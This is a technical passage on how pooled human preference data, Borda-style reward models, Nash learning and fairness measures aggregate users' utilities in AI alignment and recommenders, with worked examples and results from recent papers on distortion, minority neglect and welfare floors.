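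Shirali and colleagues prove this generally. With at least two items, at least two types of user and any continuous model of choice, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to learn how items rank by average utility. Pooling different people is only part of the cause. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people reported numerical utilities instead of choices, ordinary least-squares regression on the pooled numbers would recover the average. But the utilities would have to be on a common scale, which raises the difficulties described earlier.

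Just knowing that two labels came from the same person helps. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much people's utility gaps vary, then correct the training for part of the flattening. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* mentions that the time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

If a person of every type labels each pair, the average can be recovered exactly, but only by using the comparisons on which all of them agree. The odds that a panel unanimously chooses x rather than y depend only on the sum of its members' utility gaps, and equal e raised to β times that sum. For a panel of three A users and two B users from the example page, the gaps in favour of R over P add up to 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.3, so at sharpness β = 10 a unanimous panel chooses R about 20 times as often as P. This ranks R and P correctly, but only about one panel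 in 9,000 would be unanimous.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any method like DPO that reliably finds the best average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. They tested training only on unanimous labels, using an 8-billion-parameter language model and three simulated types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. This raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be tedious for real labellers and expensive for a developer.

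### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

As the copy R2 showed in the section on rankings, a Borda score depends on what else is on the list. In pooled comparisons, it also depends on how often each competitor is sampled. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large types of user and three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
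| Second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | **5.0** | 4.0 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers sampled for comparison, and the other two share the rest equally, answer 2 gets the highest score. At 4%, answer 1 does. This change happens even with unlimited comparisons, so it isn't a sampling error.

Mediocre items can also beat items with a higher average value. In another example, one type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second type has the reverse preferences, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries average 1.33 and medium ones 1.0, but medium summaries win slightly more of their comparisons (50.3%) and get the highest score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as typical of Borda, which tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. Borda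 doesn't always do this. On the example page, sharp choices replace the compromise R with P, which 40 users find worthless.

To see whether this matters outside invented examples, Shirali and colleagues used surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with options from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). The researchers estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party, then ranked the options by average utility and by Borda score. D, the Republicans' first choice, had the highest average utility. C had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Changing how often each option was sampled, by a total of 20 percentage points, was enough to put a different option first.

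Across 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, some change in sampling could reorder the options for 306 questions (20%) and replace the top option for 136 (9%). For half of those 306, a shift of less than 23 points was enough. These percentages may not carry over to feeds or assistants, because the utilities come from an assumed model of choice and survey respondents describing their own plans aren't choosing something for everyone.

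Near-duplicates are a common cause of lopsided sampling. A language model asked for several answers often produces the same one in different words. Suppose the sharpness on the example page is 6, so P scores highest, with an average win rate of 0.563 compared with 0.549 for R. If two near-copies of Q are added to the page, most comparisons are against Q or something like it. R does slightly better than P in those comparisons, so R moves ahead, 0.587 to 0.581.

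*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, who weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it. Three copies of Q would then split roughly the weight that Q had alone, and P would rank first again. The remedy makes the scores stable, but they still depend on how the developer measures similarity. If the measure treats a polite refusal and a rude one as near-copies, they share one weight even though users may feel very differently about the two.

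### How much average utility a method can lose

Distortion measures the damage in the worst case. It is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, for whichever population makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 2 means that a method always achieves at least half of what was possible. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for users whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose with sharpness β. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

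(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many items. For large β, this is about half the sharpness.

The proof uses a population like the one with V and W, in which a minority cares strongly about one item and the majority cares slightly about the rest. V's average there is nearly five times W's, close to the limit of 5.0 at sharpness 10. With more comparisons per user, a method that studies each person's choices together might do better. The limit still applies to any rule, including Borda, that gives little probability to an item that loses to every other item.

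| Choice sharpness | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The last column applies when training can move the assistant any distance from the original model. Borda's true distortion is below that limit, but for large β it is at least about β, which is twice the best possible distortion.

Standard training can do far worse when the assistant has to stay close to the original model. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, here called K, L and M. Suppose the sharpness is 10 and nearly everyone values M at 1, K at 0.1 and L at 0. The other 3 users in 10,000 value L at 1 and both K and M at 0. Almost all comparisons include M, which nearly always wins. L beats M about 3.5 times in 10,000, because of those few users, and K beats M about 2.7 times, so L gets a higher score than K. This would be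 harmless if the assistant could give answer M. But if the original model almost never produces M, and training can't move far enough to change that, the choice is between K and L. Training then favours L, even though its average utility is less than a three-hundredth of K's.

In cases like this one, the distortion grows exponentially with the sharpness. If the two answers in a pair aren't sampled independently, the distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, fits the same kind of model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real training data come close to them. On the example page, choosing P instead of R gives a ratio of only 0.66/0.60, or 1.1.

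The bounds also depend on people choosing somewhat at random, because how inconsistently they choose indicates how strong their preferences are. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) instead assumes that users report their true rankings without randomness, and that a user's utility for an item is a weighted sum of the item's *d* features, as in many recommender systems. The best lottery's distortion then grows with √*d*, while the distortion of any rule that picks a single item grows at least as fast as *d*². Neither growth rate depends on the number of items, so adding items to the catalogue, even duplicates, doesn't weaken the guarantee.

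### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee in Gölz and colleagues' model. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, rather than to give each answer a score. They then have versions of the assistant compete to produce the preferred answer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where no other way of answering would win more than half the time.

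For a fixed list of items, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, an idea that Germain Kreweras introduced in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. If a random user chooses between an item drawn from a maximal lottery and one drawn from any other lottery, the user is at least as likely to choose the first item as the second.

In the three-group example from the section on rankings, P beats R by 65 to 35, R beats Q by 75 to 25, and Q beats P by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery shows P 50% of the time, Q 30% and R 20%. Against a rival that always shows P, the lottery loses by 30 when it shows R and wins by 20 when it shows Q, so its average margin is zero. Its average margin is also zero against a rival that always shows Q or one that always shows R.

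Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a single score can't represent a cycle like this. They prove that scores can reproduce all the majority preferences if and only if there is no cycle. Reproducing the percentages is harder. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that the fitted gaps have to add up around every loop of items. On the example page at sharpness 10, the pooled choices imply a gap of 0.29 between P and R and of 0.43 between R and Q. P should therefore lead Q by about 0.73, but the choices between those two imply a gap of only 0.41, so no set of scores fits the percentages even though there is no cycle.

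*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) recommends maximal lotteries because they respect majorities. If an item beats every other item by majority, a maximal lottery always selects it. On the example page, it would therefore show P with or without the copy R2, even though adding R2 changed the Borda winner.

R has the higher average utility, however. Gölz and colleagues suggest that someone might, 1% of the time, choose their least favourite item over their favourite, which means a sharpness of about 4.6 and a guarantee of about 2.3 for Nash learning. At that sharpness, the page's users choose P over R 50.3% of the time, so Nash learning would always show P, while an ordinary reward model would still rank R first. Nash learning does worse here despite its better guarantee, because the guarantee only covers the worst case. Developers who replace each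 pair's labels with the majority's choice before training, a common practice according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, would also get P.

The page also shows that a maximal lottery can put all its probability on one item. Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning produces a mixture only if no answer beats every other by majority. They regard mixtures as a way to preserve minority preferences, and show that such a winning answer becomes very unlikely as the number of answers grows. But their model gives every possible ranking some chance of occurring. With single-peaked preferences, like those on the example page, there is always a winner apart from ties, and the minority gets nothing from the lottery unless it likes that winner.

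Maximal lotteries handle exact duplicates well because copies share the original's probability. Near-copies can change the outcome, however similar they are. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proves that the outcome of its variant, which keeps a separate set of results for each group of users, doesn't change when someone adds versions that are no better than an existing model. This property is more useful for leaderboards, where developers can enter several versions of a model.

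### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

If every item has its own score, a fitted Bradley–Terry model never contradicts a unanimous preference, because an item that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail for real reward models, which calculate scores from an answer's features. In 2024, Luise Ge and others proved that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can rank one answer below another that every user likes less.

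Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with an example that needs only one user. Suppose this user's utility is 0.1 times an answer's first feature plus 1 times its second, and there are three answers:

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | User's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
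| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

If training limits the overall size of the weights, it puts almost all of the weight on the first feature. This clearly separates a from b and c, which matters in two of the three comparisons. Answers b and c are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the training loss, and c ends up below b. Disagreement between users has the same effect as a limit on the weights, because a large score difference adds a lot to the loss when many users chose the lower-scored answer.

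Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem persists for more flexible models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Under suitable assumptions, a linear model does respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space evenly and the compared answers are always equally far apart. Even then, it can contradict the majority. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, although developers could choose or reweight comparisons to get closer.

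In a large population, few preferences are unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the requirement matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, that developers use to judge answers. It is hard to defend an assistant that favours one answer over another when the favoured answer is worse on every principle.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, examine how much a linear score must be corrected to meet such requirements. A linear score on a single feature can only rank items in increasing or decreasing order of that feature. If the example page's items have the values 0 for P, 1 for R and 2 for Q, no weight will put R first. They therefore allow each item a small correction to its score and look for the smallest total correction that respects unanimous preferences and,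 as far as cycles permit, majorities. The corrections work only for items already in the data, so they also train the linear part to make fewer mistakes without them. On a dataset of real people's preferences about deliberation, the linear part trained this way violated the requirements only 16% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

### Missing the average and neglecting a minority

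Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather see information about things other than the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms those who need it.

This could be either of two failures. Suppose 80 of 100 students lose 0.1 each when the chatbot mentions the grant. If the other 20 gain 0.9 each, the gains total 18 and the losses 8, so the chatbot has missed the best average by leaving the grant out. If they gain only 0.3 each, the gains total 6, which is less than the losses. The chatbot has then found the best average, but 20 students still don't learn how they could afford college. If students almost always choose the response they prefer, even when the preference is slight,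 both cases produce the same log, with about 80% of choices against the grant.

A developer can address the first failure with better information, such as ratings, linked labels or questions about how much an answer matters. Better information doesn't help with the second failure, which requires different welfare weights, a curved welfare function or a guaranteed minimum. Gölz and colleagues call a high average "necessary, but not sufficient". *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to groups within it.

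Fixing the first failure can make the second worse. In the summary example, the pooled scores favour medium length, which gives each type of user a value of 1. A method that correctly maximised the average would instead select long or short summaries, which give one type of user a value of 4 and the other two types 0.

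## Measuring who loses from averaging

A platform can find out whom its shared objective serves badly by running an audit in four steps:

1. Choose whose results to compare, either groups (such as speakers of one language) or individual users.
2. Estimate how much utility each user gets from the current ranking.
3. Fit a model to each group, estimate what its members would get from that model, and subtract what they get now. The difference is the group regret.
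4. Repeat the calculation for other rankings, and work out how much average utility each one gives up.

With the true utilities and each person counted once, the audit of the example page gives these results:

| What the page shows | Regret of A | Regret of B | Average utility | Average given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 9% |
| R | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0% |
| R ten times in eleven, otherwise Q (maximin) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 4% |
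| P and Q equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 24% |

The last two rows both give the groups equal regret, but everyone is worse off in the last row. An audit that reported only the gap between the groups would rate them the same.

The third step is hard because a model trained only on a small group's data may be worse than the shared one. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, researchers trained a recommender on a random fifth of users, added users of one type, and tested it again on the original fifth. Adding very active users with niche tastes improved the results for niche users by up to 10%. In all three datasets, it also helped the average user more than adding any other type did. A model for group B that discards everyone else's data would therefore understate B's regret, which could even be negative. A better benchmark learns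 from all the data but is tuned to predict B users' choices.

### How high the price of fairness can be

*The Price of Fairness*, by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, derives upper bounds on the price of fairness for problems such as air traffic control, where the schedule with the lowest total delay cost can leave some airlines worse off than before. The bounds assume that the planner can mix outcomes, as a page does when it rotates items. If *n* players could each get the same maximum utility on their own, the price is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* for the Nash product and 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² for maximin.

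| Players | Nash product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the first figure to 6.7%. The maximin figures can't be lowered. Suppose two equally large groups share a page that shows one of two items at a time. The first item is worth 1 to the first group and 0.5 to the second, and the second item is worth 0 to the first group and 1 to the second. Always showing the first item gives an average of 0.75. Maximin shows it two-thirds of the time, which gives everyone 0.67, or 11% less.

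Fairness reduces the total most when serving one player takes resources from several others. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of a network with three links, each with a capacity of 1, and five connections. Three of the connections need one link each, and the other two need all three links. Giving each short connection a whole link produces a total of 3 but leaves nothing for the long ones. Maximin gives every connection a third of a link's capacity, for a total of 1.67, which is 44% less.

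Groups of unequal size don't meet the equal-maximum assumption, because the larger one can add more to the total. For a 60–40 split, Bertsimas and colleagues' more general formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of the total lost under maximin. The worst case is actually about 18%, which happens when one item is worth 1 to A users and 0.25 to B users, and the other is worth 0 to A users and 1 to B users. The loss on the example page is 4%, far below that worst case. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* derives exact limits of this kind for any number of players.

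These limits are useful for a few large groups, but they give almost no information when every user counts as a player. They also no longer hold if one item must be shown permanently. Suppose each of two equal groups has a favourite worth 1 to its members and nothing to the other group, and the only compromise is worth 0.05 to everyone. Maximin picks the compromise, which gives an average of 0.05, 90% below the attainable 0.5.

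### Errors from clicks and small groups

In practice, an audit has to estimate utility, usually from clicks, and this can hide regret. If a page has shown only P, its log contains no reactions to Q, so a model fitted to B users' clicks would also recommend P. The audit would then report zero regret for group B when the true figure is 1.0. To detect this regret, the platform can show Q to some B users or ask people what they would rather have seen.

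Small groups cause a different problem. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as recommenders of films, jobs and musicians. It scored each list of ten recommendations from 0 to 1, with higher scores when items the user later chose were nearer the top. In the jobs data, grouping the 523 users by degree, experience and field of study together produced 36 groups, with a median of seven people. The worst-served quarter of groups scored zero under every model.

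Chance could explain much of what looks like severe neglect. Even the most successful model listed a job the user later applied for in only 6.5% of cases. If every user had the same 6.5% chance of a hit, about 62% of groups of seven would still have no hits.

Averages can also hide differences within groups. The film data had 620 users in 12 groups, defined by gender, age and whether they worked. For the model with the best results, the Gini index was 0.13 between groups and 0.71 between individuals. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that recommendations can be very fair to groups and very unfair to individuals.

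The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, so the averages of groups of 31, the median size, would differ by about 0.06 through chance alone, close to the observed 0.055. The second half is less certain because 62% of users had no hits in their list, which alone puts the individual index at 0.62 or higher. Some of these users may have tastes that the model misses, while others may have been unlucky in a single test that covered ten films out of about 3,000. Scoring each user on several lists would help distinguish these explanations.

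### Fairness measures that disagree

The choice of measure can reverse an audit's conclusion. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, compared seven recommenders on four datasets. On one short-video dataset, the recommender with the least relevant lists was the fairest of the seven by standard deviation between users and the least fair by the Gini index. Nearly all its users got nothing useful, so their scores were similar and the standard deviation was small. The few who did get something useful held almost all of the total score, which made the Gini index high.

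They also tested the measures on a case with a known answer. They first gave every user relevant items, then replaced the lists of 10% of users at a time with irrelevant ones. Unfairness should peak when about half of the users have bad lists and vanish when everyone does. The standard deviation followed this pattern. The Gini index kept rising as quality fell, and two other measures barely changed.

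Rampisela and colleagues propose a measure, Pairwise User unFairness, which also passed the test. It averages the differences in quality between all pairs of users, giving more weight to pairs with similar histories. They reason that fairness means treating similar people similarly, and that someone with very unusual taste can't expect the same quality as someone who likes popular items.

That makes it poorly suited to detecting the harm this audit is about. If the example page shows P and the two groups' histories have nothing in common, users within each group get the same quality, and differences between the groups get no weight because those users are dissimilar. The page would therefore score as perfectly fair, although 40 users get nothing.

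Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, warns that researchers often propose fairness measures without working out which recommendations would score best or worst. Combining fairness and quality into one number adds further problems. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, study fairness to items, which concerns how often each item appears. They compute the best attainable combinations of fairness and relevance, choose one of them, and measure how far a system is from it. In their illustration, the system with the highest average of the two scores is the furthest from the chosen combination. An audit of users can avoid much of this trouble by publishing each group's utility and regret alongside any summary measure.

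### Why a shared model fits the majority

Implicit weights are one reason a shared model may serve a small group badly, but the model can still favour the majority after a platform corrects the weights.

One cause is limited capacity. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of a model that can learn only one number for two groups, whose correct values are −1 and 1. Suppose 60% of users are at −1. If training minimises the average squared error, the model learns −0.2, a compromise between the groups. If it minimises the average absolute error, the model learns −1, and the other 40% have no effect on the result. Capacity and data are the same in both cases, so the choice of error measure also matters.

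Another cause is a lack of examples. Group B supplies 360 of the example page's 1,200 interactions and group A supplies 840, so random error in an estimate for B is about 1.5 times as large as for A. Counting each B interaction twice would correct the weights but add no information.

For people with niche tastes, the amount of data about each item may matter more than weights. In the three datasets of *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, the half of users with the less popular tastes supplied between 50% and 55% of the interactions, so as a group they had at least their proportional weight. But the items they chose had far fewer interactions each, so a model had less evidence about them.

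A third cause is the way many recommenders represent people. Matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering, represents each user and each item as a list of numbers, or vector. It predicts a high rating when the user's vector points in nearly the same direction as the item's. Suppose one item's vector points east, a second's points north and a third's points north-east. The vector of someone who loves the first two equally would also point north-east, so the third item would get a higher score than either favourite.

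### Stereotyping of users with two interests

*The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can make some combinations of items impossible to recommend. Even if every item is the top recommendation for some possible user, there can be pairs that no possible user would get as their top two. These tend to be pairs that few people like together, because training moves the two items' vectors apart.

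The simulation used to measure who would be affected had 20,000 users, 500 items and five topics. A fifth of the users were in a minority, and each of them liked one minority topic and one majority topic. If the top two recommendations had followed these users' true preferences, about 45% of the items would have come from the minority topic. Under the trained system, over 99% did. The system never showed a minority user one item from each topic, although 30% of the pairs based on true preferences would have been mixed.

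This is the opposite of the usual complaint that recommenders push popular items on everyone. The minority users got plenty of minority items but lost access to their other interest. They liked the items they got, so the 99% figure measures how distorted the mix was rather than how much utility they lost.

Guo and colleagues also trained the same kind of model on ten million film ratings from MovieLens. Only 8% of the possible pairs among 400 popular films were any user's top two. The most similar pairs appeared almost 100 times as often as the least similar ones. Nobody knows these users' true preferences, so we can't tell from this result how many of the missing pairs they wanted. Longer vectors didn't help in the simulations with standard training. In theory, giving each user several vectors and scoring each item by its best match removes the limitation.

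### What recent measurements show

By 2025, researchers had reported that recommenders serve some users worse than others. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) cites studies that documented such differences by taste, language, gender and age. More recent measurements have had more mixed results.

The clearest recent evidence of harm is the Goodreads experiment described in the first section, in which a language model suggested popular books to readers who would have preferred niche ones. Simulations from 2025 point the same way. (The next section covers measurements of this kind for reward models.)

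In the film data of Rampisela and colleagues, by contrast, differences between demographic groups were no larger than chance would produce under the best model. The groups did differ in the music data, which had 16,611 users in 29 groups, enough to detect smaller differences. The F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them and is about 1 when groups differ only by chance, ranged from 1.8 to 4.4. Individuals still differed much more than groups did. Giving the models each user's gender, age and country generally had little effect.

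Being in a minority doesn't reliably predict worse service. A system may serve demographic groups equally well because their members' tastes overlap, while people with unusual tastes are spread across all of them. An audit that compares only men with women, or young users with old ones, could miss the people whom averaging harms most. Grouping users by taste is more likely to find them, but the system's estimates of taste may be wrong for these same users.

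### When badly served users leave

The gap can grow if people stop using a service that suits them badly. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this with a simple model, in which each group changes from one round to the next as follows:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share who stay falls as the system's errors for that group increase. The platform then retrains on the people who remain.

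Suppose the chance that someone keeps using the example page equals their utility from it, and 18 new A users and 16 new B users join each round. While the page shows R, 42 of the 60 A users and 24 of the 40 B users stay, so newcomers exactly replace those who leave. If the page switches to P, all the A users stay and all the B users leave, so after one round there are 78 A users and 16 B users. Group A now makes up 83% of users, so P comes first even when the platform counts each person once.

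The average utility of current users has meanwhile risen from 0.60 to 0.83, so a company that tracked only this average would consider the switch a success.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that averaging can lead to this outcome even when both groups start out equal in size and equally well served, if improving the system for one group harms the other enough and users are sensitive enough to errors. In the one-number model with squared errors, 0 serves two equal groups equally well. But if the share of users who stay is e^(−error), a split of 51% to 49% shifts the learned number slightly towards the larger group, more of the smaller group leaves, and the difference in size grows by about a tenth each round. With absolute errors, the number jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size, so the equal split is unstable however users react.

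Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, a form of worst-case training that doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the smallest group size to protect, such as 20% of users. Training then minimises the average error under the worst of many reweightings of the data, including ones that put all the weight on a group of that size. In practice, this means ignoring examples whose error is below a threshold and penalising the rest by the square of the excess. When 90% of users are at −1 and 10% at 1, ordinary training with absolute errors gives −1, while worst-case training gives a number close to 0.

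The method can't distinguish a neglected group from bad data. An example may have a large error because the system serves that person badly, because the person clicked by accident, or because someone is trying to manipulate the system. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

The first test of worst-case training used a simulated classification task with two groups that started at the same size. Under ordinary training, one group usually began to lose accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training kept that group's accuracy at about 80%.

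A second test used a program that suggests the next word as people type. The researchers trained versions of it on 366,361 tweets, varying the shares of African-American English and Standard American English. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers, who each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the program from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. From these answers, the researchers simulated how the two groups would grow or shrink.

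Worst-case training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, while the majority's results fell only slightly. The minority ended up more satisfied than the majority, perhaps because people valued help with slang more than help with common words. But the workers were copying tweets in a dialect that may not have been their own, and nobody actually left. So the test is better evidence that the training method helps than that the feedback loop occurs in practice.

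Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, extend the model to systems that already apply a fairness rule. They assume that a group gets better service as its share of users grows, and that the groups start in the same proportions as their new arrivals. Under these assumptions, if one group is initially more likely to stay, its share keeps growing and the other's keeps shrinking.

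Common fairness rules don't necessarily prevent this decline, and can make it worse if they equalise something other than what makes people stay. For instance, a feed could give both groups a proportional number of places and still lose the B users because they judge it by the first item. Zhang and colleagues show that a platform can choose a suitable rule if it knows why users leave, which it rarely does.

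An audit should therefore include people who have left. It could follow everyone who joined in the same month and compare how many members of each group are still active a year later. A difference doesn't prove that the ranking caused it, since people also leave for other reasons. A randomised test like the one described earlier for light users could show how much the ranking contributes.

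## Reducing the loss to small groups

Suppose again that the example page has 75 A users and 25 B users. P has the highest average utility, 0.75, so the page shows P and the B users get nothing. A platform that wants to help them can keep its single objective and change how it treats group B's data or utility. There are four main ways to do this:

| Remedy | What the platform has to know | Cost on the example page |
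|---|---|---|
| Give group B's data more weight, so that R wins | Who supplied each row | Average falls 10%, to 0.675 |
| Guarantee B users a utility of at least 0.3 | Each group's utilities, measured from a meaningful zero | Average falls 5%, to 0.7125 |
| Fit a model to each group and apply maximin | The same, plus enough data to fit group B's model | Average falls 15%, to 0.636 |
| Collect more feedback from B users | Where its predictions about them are wrong | The price of the feedback |

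### Giving scarce data more weight

To give a group that supplies a share *w* of the data a share *t* of the total weight, the platform weights each of the group's rows by *t*/*w*. On the original page, B users were 40% of the users but supplied 30% of the interactions. Counting each person once means weighting B rows by 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 and A rows by 0.60/0.70 = 0.86, which puts R back in first place.

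With only 25 B users, P still scores highest when each person counts equally. R scores highest if each B user counts between 1.5 and 5.25 times as much as an A user, so a platform that knows the utilities doesn't need a precise weight.

Large weights make a platform's estimates noisier. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted rows that would give the same random error. It equals the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a log has 1,000 rows and the platform wants groups A and B to have equal weight. If 250 rows come from group B, each counts three times and the effective sample size is 750. If only 20 do, each counts 49 times and the effective sample size is 78. One accidental click by a B user would then count as much as 49 deliberate clicks by A users. Capping the multiplier at 10 would raise the effective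 sample size to 467, but group B would have only 17% of the total weight.

With reward models, the right weights can also differ from one question to the next. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce any weighted average of the labellers' preferences if the developer knows who made each choice and can weight people differently on each question. On the original 60–40 page, with choices of sharpness 10, reproducing the average utilities requires giving the B users' choices 63% of the weight when the items are P and R, 12% when they are P and Q, and 7% when they are R and Q. The weights are this uneven because it is hard to tell from a choice rate near 100% how strong a preference is. But a developer who knew enough to calculate these weights would already know everyone's utilities and could average those directly.

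If a developer doesn't know which labeller made each choice, they can only change how often each question appears. At most one set of scores can match the pooled choices exactly, regardless of the mix of questions.

### Guaranteeing a minimum

A welfare floor is a minimum utility that the objective has to give a person or group. The platform chooses the outcome with the highest average utility among those that meet the floor.

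Suppose the floor for B users is 0.3. If the page shows R a fraction *x* of the time and P otherwise, a B user gets 0.6*x* and the average is 0.75 − 0.075*x*. The average falls as *x* rises, so the platform shows R as rarely as the floor allows, which is half the time. A users then get 0.85, B users get 0.3, and the average is 0.7125.

This floor is binding, meaning the platform would otherwise choose something that violates it. A binding floor acts as extra weight on the people it protects. If we add *η* to group B's weight of 0.25 and leave group A's at 0.75, P still scores 0.75, while R scores 0.675 + 0.6*η*. The two are equal when *η* is 0.125, which gives group B a third of the total weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the general version, in which each person's weight rises from *w* to *w* + *η*, and *η* is zero for anyone whose floor isn't binding.

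As the section on welfare weights showed, P, R and every mix of them tie at this weight, so the floor is still needed to set the page's proportions. *η* also measures how much the average falls per unit of increase in the floor, for small increases. Raising the floor by 0.01 lowers the average by 0.01 × 0.125, or 0.00125.

| Floor for B users | What the page shows | Utility to each A user | Average | Extra weight on group B |
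|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 0.3 | P and R equally often | 0.85 | 0.7125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | R five times in six, otherwise P | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | R and Q equally often | 0.35 | 0.4625 | 1.0625 |

Once the floor rises above 0.6, the page has to start showing Q, and each further 0.01 causes 8.5 times as much loss as before. A platform that raises a floor gradually can watch for such a jump, which makes floors easier to set than weights. If the same floor also applies to A users, it can't exceed 0.636, the maximin value.

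A floor can also depend on what other people gain. In one version that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, each person has a degree of public spirit *γ* between 0 and 1 and accepts a personal loss if (1 − *γ*) times the loss is no more than *γ* times the gain in the average. Switching the page from R to P costs each B user 0.6 and raises the average by 0.075, so B users accept it only if *γ* is at least 0.89.

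To test floors on real preferences, the researchers used data from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset who had each made at least 20 comparisons. They described the answers by 15 features, estimated how much each annotator cared about each feature, and calculated everyone's utility under several ways of combining the preferences. Maximising average utility, ordinary pooled training, and letting a randomly drawn annotator decide each left some annotators worse off than a random choice between answers would have. Individual floors removed these losses but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it further.

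A small number of annotators whose floors were binding caused most of the loss. If one of them had left the dataset, everyone else would have gained. Some of these annotators may have unusual tastes, but others may only have tastes that were badly estimated. The researchers calculated how much each annotator's participation helped or harmed every other annotator, using two random halves of the data separately, and the two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.39. A floor for a group's average would be less sensitive to estimation errors, but it would miss badly served people within the group.

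A floor on a group's utility also needs a zero point, which comparisons don't supply. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, train an assistant on comparisons from a target population and a protected group, and require a minimum average utility for the protected group. They note that a developer could instead require a certain gain over an existing assistant, although the choice of baseline then matters, as it does for the Nash product.

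Latham and Moharrami also offer a cautious version that allows for estimation error. If group B's utility could be 0.05 lower than estimated, the platform can set the example page's target for the group at 0.35 instead of 0.30, which lowers the average by only 0.006. If the error could be 0.4, the target has to be 0.70, and the average drops to 0.57. So a floor tends to lower the average more when the platform has little data on the group it protects. The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so the group could still get poor answers on one subject.

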